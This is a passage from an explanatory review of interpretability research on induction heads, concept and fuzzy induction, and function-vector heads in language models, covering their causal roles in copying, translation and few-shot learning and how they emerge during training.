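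The causal evidence is therefore good for separate speech heads but weaker for separate text heads. The task always required speech as output, so heads that copy text were needed less. Testing the same groups on a task with written output would show whether the pattern reverses. The figure of 25 also depends on the cut-off, since a head ranked 49th for speech and 52nd for text counts as specific to speech. On random tokens, the scores were distributed similarly across heads for speech, text and a mixture of both, although their strength varied. This suggests that many of the heads copy both speech and text, but to different degrees.

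### One head, several jobs

An induction head can have more than one job, as the sentence about Mary and John shows. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced a circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 Small that largely produces the answer "Mary". Heads 5.5 and 6.9 help to detect the repeated "John". They attend from the second "John" to the token after the first, but copying that token would not help with the answer. Later heads instead use the output of 5.5 and 6.9 as a signal of where the name first appeared, and reduce the attention that the answering heads give to "John".

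To test what this signal contains, the researchers replaced the outputs of the induction heads, and of other heads that detect repeats, with outputs from different sentences. Changing the position information reduced Mary's lead over John at least 88% as much as replacing the outputs of the later heads that pass the signal on. Changing the names but keeping their positions had less than 8% of that effect. The signal therefore contains the repeated name's position and very little information about which name it was.

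Removing the induction heads from the circuit shows how much they contribute. With all 26 heads in the circuit and the rest of the model's heads held at their averages, Mary leads by about 3.1 logits. Without heads 5.5 and 6.9 and two weaker induction heads, 5.8 and 5.9, the lead falls to 0.97. Restoring only 5.5 raises it to 2.12, and restoring only 6.9 raises it to 1.46. So several heads share this job, and they also copy tokens elsewhere.

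Kissane and colleagues later found that the position signal indicates whether the repeated name first came before or after "and". They replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with those from altered sentences. When they changed the names and added filler text, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and", 93% of these outputs' contribution to the lead remained, compared with 43% when they changed only "and" to "alongside".

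Head 5.1 is not part of this circuit, probably because it usually needs more than one matching token. The first "John" follows "and" and the second follows a comma, so only one token matches, which is enough for head 5.5. The heads' roles in this real task are therefore consistent with how they differ on random tokens.

Some induction heads also do work that requires a different attention pattern. In the two-layer model that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied, head 1.5 sometimes attends to earlier words such as "Brazil" without matching the current text to anything earlier. This raises the probability that those words will appear again, which the researchers call parroting. When they added the routes needed for parroting to their explanation, its score rose from 55.2% to 73.5%, a larger gain than they got from longer matches. By contrast, heads 5.5 and 6.9 in GPT-2 Small attend in the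 usual way, and later heads put the result to another use.

Kissane and colleagues inspected the top ten features of each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small to see how common multiple roles are. All ten features seemed closely related in only 14 heads. They concluded that about 90% of the heads are polysemantic, meaning they do at least two unrelated jobs. They confirmed one case by removing heads. Removing head 10.2 did more damage than removing any of the other 11 heads in layer 10, both to copying digits from earlier in the text and to completing web addresses.

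The 90% covers all attention heads, so the share among induction heads could differ. The figure also depends on how broadly one defines a job. All ten features of head 5.10 respond to the topic of the text and make related words more likely, but the researchers counted the head as polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated. They acknowledge that it could equally count as having one general job.

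The method can also miss roles that are not among a head's ten strongest features. For example, all ten for head 6.9 were induction features, although the head also helps GPT-2 Small to answer "Mary".

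## Heads that copy words, meanings and tasks

Copying one token at a time works well when a passage repeats exactly, but it is often not enough. Language models split many words into pieces that mean little by themselves, such as "card" and "inals" for "cardinals". An ordinary induction head can reproduce this word if it appeared earlier in the text, because the head finds the earlier "card" and copies the "inals" that followed it. It can't translate the word, because the French equivalent has different pieces and often a different number of them. Many useful parallels are also loose, as when a summary restates an article in new words or two lines of a poem share only a rhyme. Some heads handle such cases by copying something other than a token, while others copy a token but find it through a looser match.

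### Two routes for copying text

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, searched for heads that copy whole words in four open models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They call these concept induction heads, and call the ordinary kind token induction heads. Their test relies on the second token of a word:

1. Write some random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", which has the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". After a line break, repeat the random tokens. The model should now predict "waxwing".
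2. Make a second version with different tokens before the line break, so that nothing there helps to predict the word.
3. Take one head's output at the last random token of the first version and insert it at the same place in the second. Then add "w" to the text and measure how much the inserted output raises the probability of "ax".

If c₂ is the second token of the word, the concept copying score of a head is

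score = average over words of [P(c₂ with the inserted output) − P(c₂ without it)].

The researchers inserted the output at the position where the next token was "w". A head that copied only the next token would make "w" more likely but not "ax", so a rise in the probability of "ax" suggests that the head copied information about the whole word. To find token induction heads, the researchers replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the first one.

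To check whether high-scoring heads simply copy several tokens in a row, the researchers also measured the effect on the second of several random tokens. The largest effects were at most a third as large as those for real words. The effects of single heads are tiny, however. The top concept head in Llama-2-7B, head 14.1, raised the probability of the second token by only 0.0011, which was still about ten times the runner-up's effect.

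The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. When Llama-2-7B is about to copy "windowpane", which is split into the tokens "window", "p" and "ane", token induction heads attend to "window" and concept induction heads attend to "ane". Each position can only use the text up to that point, so "ane" is the earliest position where the model can combine all three tokens into one word.

Few heads rank highly on both scores. The scores were uncorrelated in Llama-3-8B and negatively correlated in the other three models. Each model still had a few heads in the top 64 for both, such as head 11.2 in Llama-2-7B, the third-strongest token induction head, which also attends to the ends of words.

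The researchers then removed each kind of head. They gave the models a list of ten words followed by a second list, and asked for the last item of the second list. Depending on the task, that list contained translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. In Llama-2-7B the results were:

| Task | Token induction heads removed | Concept induction heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Fails | Little effect |
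| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Little effect | Large drop |
| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |

The gap between translation and nonsense copying was widest with 80 heads removed, about 8% of the model's 1,024. The model could still copy English words after either removal because both kinds of head can copy them, so a test that uses only English words would not reveal the difference. Some of the apparent redundancy among induction heads may therefore come from heads that have different jobs but give the same answer on ordinary text.

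Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B gave broadly similar results, but removing concept heads from OLMo-2-7B also damaged nonsense copying. In Pythia-6.9B, removing token heads also damaged performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms. Pythia-6.9B was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others, and the researchers suggest that its two routes may not have fully separated. The separation was also weaker for words that are a single token.

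With 32 token induction heads removed, models that would have copied a sentence exactly began to paraphrase it. In individual examples, Llama-2-7B changed "in many cases" to "many times" and moved a phrase elsewhere in the sentence, and Llama-3-8B rewrote a four-line Python loop as a single line that does the same thing. The other three models failed to produce a correct equivalent of the loop. Feucht and colleagues compare the paraphrasing to deep dyslexia, a condition in which a person may read "canary" aloud as "parrot".

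A further experiment shows that concept heads copy a word's meaning without its language. The researchers took the heads' outputs while Llama-2-7B was translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and inserted them while it was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then gave the Chinese word for "child".

The difference is also visible in the weights. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) added up the OV circuits of the top 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7B and applied the result to the model's representations of words. They tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China, which should land nearest to Beijing. Accuracy was 80%, compared with 47% for the untransformed representations. The OV circuits of token heads worked better for some changes of spelling, such as "code" to "coding".

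### Matching on a rhyme

A head can also match loosely while copying in the usual way. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows where a head attends across a large body of text and which features explain its behaviour. The researchers, at Anthropic, found induction heads throughout Claude Haiku 3.5, one of the company's smaller commercial models. Those in early layers often copy literally, while those in the middle layers tend to match more loosely, which the researchers call fuzzy induction.

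In one poem, a head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The word "gleam" has not appeared before, so there is no exact match to find. To explain the attention, the researchers split it into contributions from pairs of features. In simplified form,

attention score(i, j) = Σ q(a) · k(b) · w(a, b), summed over all pairs of features a and b.

Here q(a) is the strength of feature a at the current position i, k(b) is the strength of feature b at the earlier position j, and w(a, b) is how strongly the QK circuit links the two. The researchers split the OV circuit's output into pairs of features in a similar way. The strongest pairs compare with literal induction as follows:

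| | Literal induction | The rhyme example |
|---|---|---|
| QK circuit, current position | The current token is A | An "ea" sound at the end of a line |
| QK circuit, earlier position | The token before this one was A | A line break after an "ee" sound |
| OV circuit, what it reads | The token here is B | The token here is a line break |
| OV circuit, what it promotes | B comes next | A line break comes next |

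This head differs from a literal induction head only in its QK circuit. Once it has found the earlier line break, it copies that token in the same way. It also handles exact repeats, attending from the "'m" of "I'm" to the token after an earlier "I'm". Other heads match a word with its translation or opposite, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first item of one list with the first item of another.

The breakdown explains what produced this head's attention in one example. The researchers did not test whether removing the head made the model's line-break predictions worse, so its importance to the model is unclear.

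The standard induction score can miss heads like this one because it only counts attention based on identical tokens. It can also miss concept induction heads, because they attend to the end of a word instead of the next token. Leading concept heads in Llama-2-7B scored no more than about 0.20 for attention to the next token, below the 0.3 cut-off that some researchers use, so counts based on the score are incomplete.

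Studies differ on which layers contain the two kinds of head. In the four open models, concept heads were concentrated in the early-middle layers, while token heads were more scattered, with many in late layers. In Haiku 3.5, literal copying was typical of early layers. This may be because one study ranked heads by their effect on the next token and the other by where they attend.

When the current token appears several times earlier in the text, a head may choose among those occurrences using looser information than exact token matches. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) examined 16 heads that make this choice in long novels. Simple rules based on the text alone, such as choosing the occurrence with the longest matching run of tokens, improved prediction only 53–60% as much as the heads' choices did. The heads sometimes correctly chose an occurrence where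 even the preceding token differed.

### Which heads matter for learning from examples

A model can often do a new task after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt, which researchers call few-shot learning. They disagree about how much of this depends on induction heads.

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, found that removing induction heads had a large effect. Like Doan and colleagues, they asked models to label strings of letters by whether they followed a pattern such as XHXH. With ten examples, Llama-3-8B labelled 91.3% of new strings correctly. Removing the 1% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, about ten heads, lowered accuracy by 31.6 percentage points to 59.7%. Guessing would give 50%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers lowered accuracy by only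 5.4 points. In InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304 heads, removing the top 1% reduced accuracy by 14.7 points.

The effect also appeared on real tasks. When Llama-3-8B judged whether sentences were subjective, removing the top 1% of heads eliminated 63.8% of the benefit of examples, while removing random heads eliminated 11.8%. But on an easier task with pairs of words, accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 96.2%.

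Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task that the examples demonstrate. To find them, the researchers first averaged each head's output over normal prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and replaced the head's output with its average. The function-vector score is the resulting gain in the probability of the right answer:

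score = P(right answer with the average inserted) − P(right answer without it).

Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and took the top 2% of heads on each score. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. The scores were still related, since heads in one group usually ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score.

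This correlation complicates removal experiments, because removing induction heads can also remove function-vector heads, which encode the task. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed the heads with the highest induction scores but kept the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, both kinds of head mattered about equally.

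Crosbie and Shutova's study did not separate the two kinds of head in this way, but it included a more specific test. The top heads stayed in place but could not attend to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. This lowered Llama-3-8B's score on the XHXH task by 26.0 points, nearly as much as removing the heads. The result supports a role for the induction pattern, but the test also stopped these heads from attending to the labels in the examples, which a function-vector head might need to identify the task. Repeating the XHXH experiment while sparing the top function-vector heads would help settle the question.

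Some of the disagreement comes from using "in-context learning" for different abilities. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the drop in loss from the 50th to the 500th token. On this measure, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. The measure can also mislead. Olsson and colleagues found that removing most other heads seemed to improve in-context learning, probably because it made ordinary prediction worse, so copying could reduce the loss by more.

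*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary 36-layer model of 3 billion parameters with two variants. The grown model started with four layers and repeatedly duplicated its middle layers during training. The looped model applied the same block of eight layers twice. The researchers removed 9% of the heads, chosen by their rank on one score but excluding the top heads on the other, and measured how much the loss rose at each position up to token 4,096.

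The damage from removing function-vector heads soon levelled off, while that from removing induction heads kept growing further into the text. Induction heads eventually mattered more in the grown and looped models, but function-vector heads mattered more throughout the text in the ordinary model. Function-vector heads also mattered more for few-shot tasks in all three models.

| Measure | What it mainly captures | Which heads matter |
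|---|---|---|
| Labelling made-up patterns from examples | Learning an arbitrary rule and retrieving a label from the prompt | Heads with high induction scores, some of which may also carry the task |
| Accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks | Recognising a task and carrying it out | Function-vector heads, especially in larger models |
| Drop in loss from token 50 to token 500 | Mostly the copying of repeated text | Induction heads more, except in small models |
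| Rise in loss at each position after removal | How much the heads contribute at each point in a text | Function-vector heads early on, and induction heads later in grown and looped models |

Most of these findings are compatible. Induction heads help more with predicting repeated text, and function-vector heads help more with following examples. The findings conflict on whether induction heads that don't also carry the task are essential for few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt's evidence against this is stronger for larger models, because they controlled for the overlap between the two kinds of head.

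Translation depends on both function-vector heads and concept heads. When Feucht and colleagues moved the outputs of function-vector heads from a French–English prompt to a German–Russian one, Llama-2-7B translated the same word into English instead of Russian. Moving the outputs of concept heads changes the word but not the language. Removing either kind of head makes the model's translations less accurate. One head can also have both roles, since the top concept head in each Llama model is also its top function-vector head.

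### Heads that change jobs during training

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads first had high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the opposite direction. Some of OLMo-2-7B's top concept heads also began as token induction heads, though the pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

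Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction may help heads develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. If so, having many induction heads early in training would have another use, since some could later specialise. But some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, so not all of them develop this way.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether models need this step. They trained a billion-parameter model but ignored its errors wherever the correct next token had followed the current token earlier in the text, which applied to 31.7% of the training tokens. The model developed fewer and weaker induction heads, and its accuracy at repeating random tokens ended about two thirds lower than that of a normally trained model. Ignoring errors on the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on copying in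 the first 5,000 steps.

The model still learned tasks whose answers are not in the prompt, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing those of Greece and China. When none of the examples contained the right answer, it averaged 22.1% over 34 tasks, against 15.1% for the normal model. Function-vector heads still formed and still mattered. Strong induction heads therefore do not seem to be a necessary stage, although the weaker ones that remained may have helped. The result also supports the idea that models have so many induction heads because ordinary text is repetitive and training on it strongly rewards copying. With much of that reward gone, fewer of them formed.

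Kapl and colleagues' grown model acquired many of its induction heads by duplication. Its 12 strongest trace back to four heads in the original four-layer network, and ten of the 12 come from just two of those four. Each copy could change independently after the duplication, but these remained strong induction heads. This fits Singh and colleagues' account, in which the training objective does not penalise duplicates.
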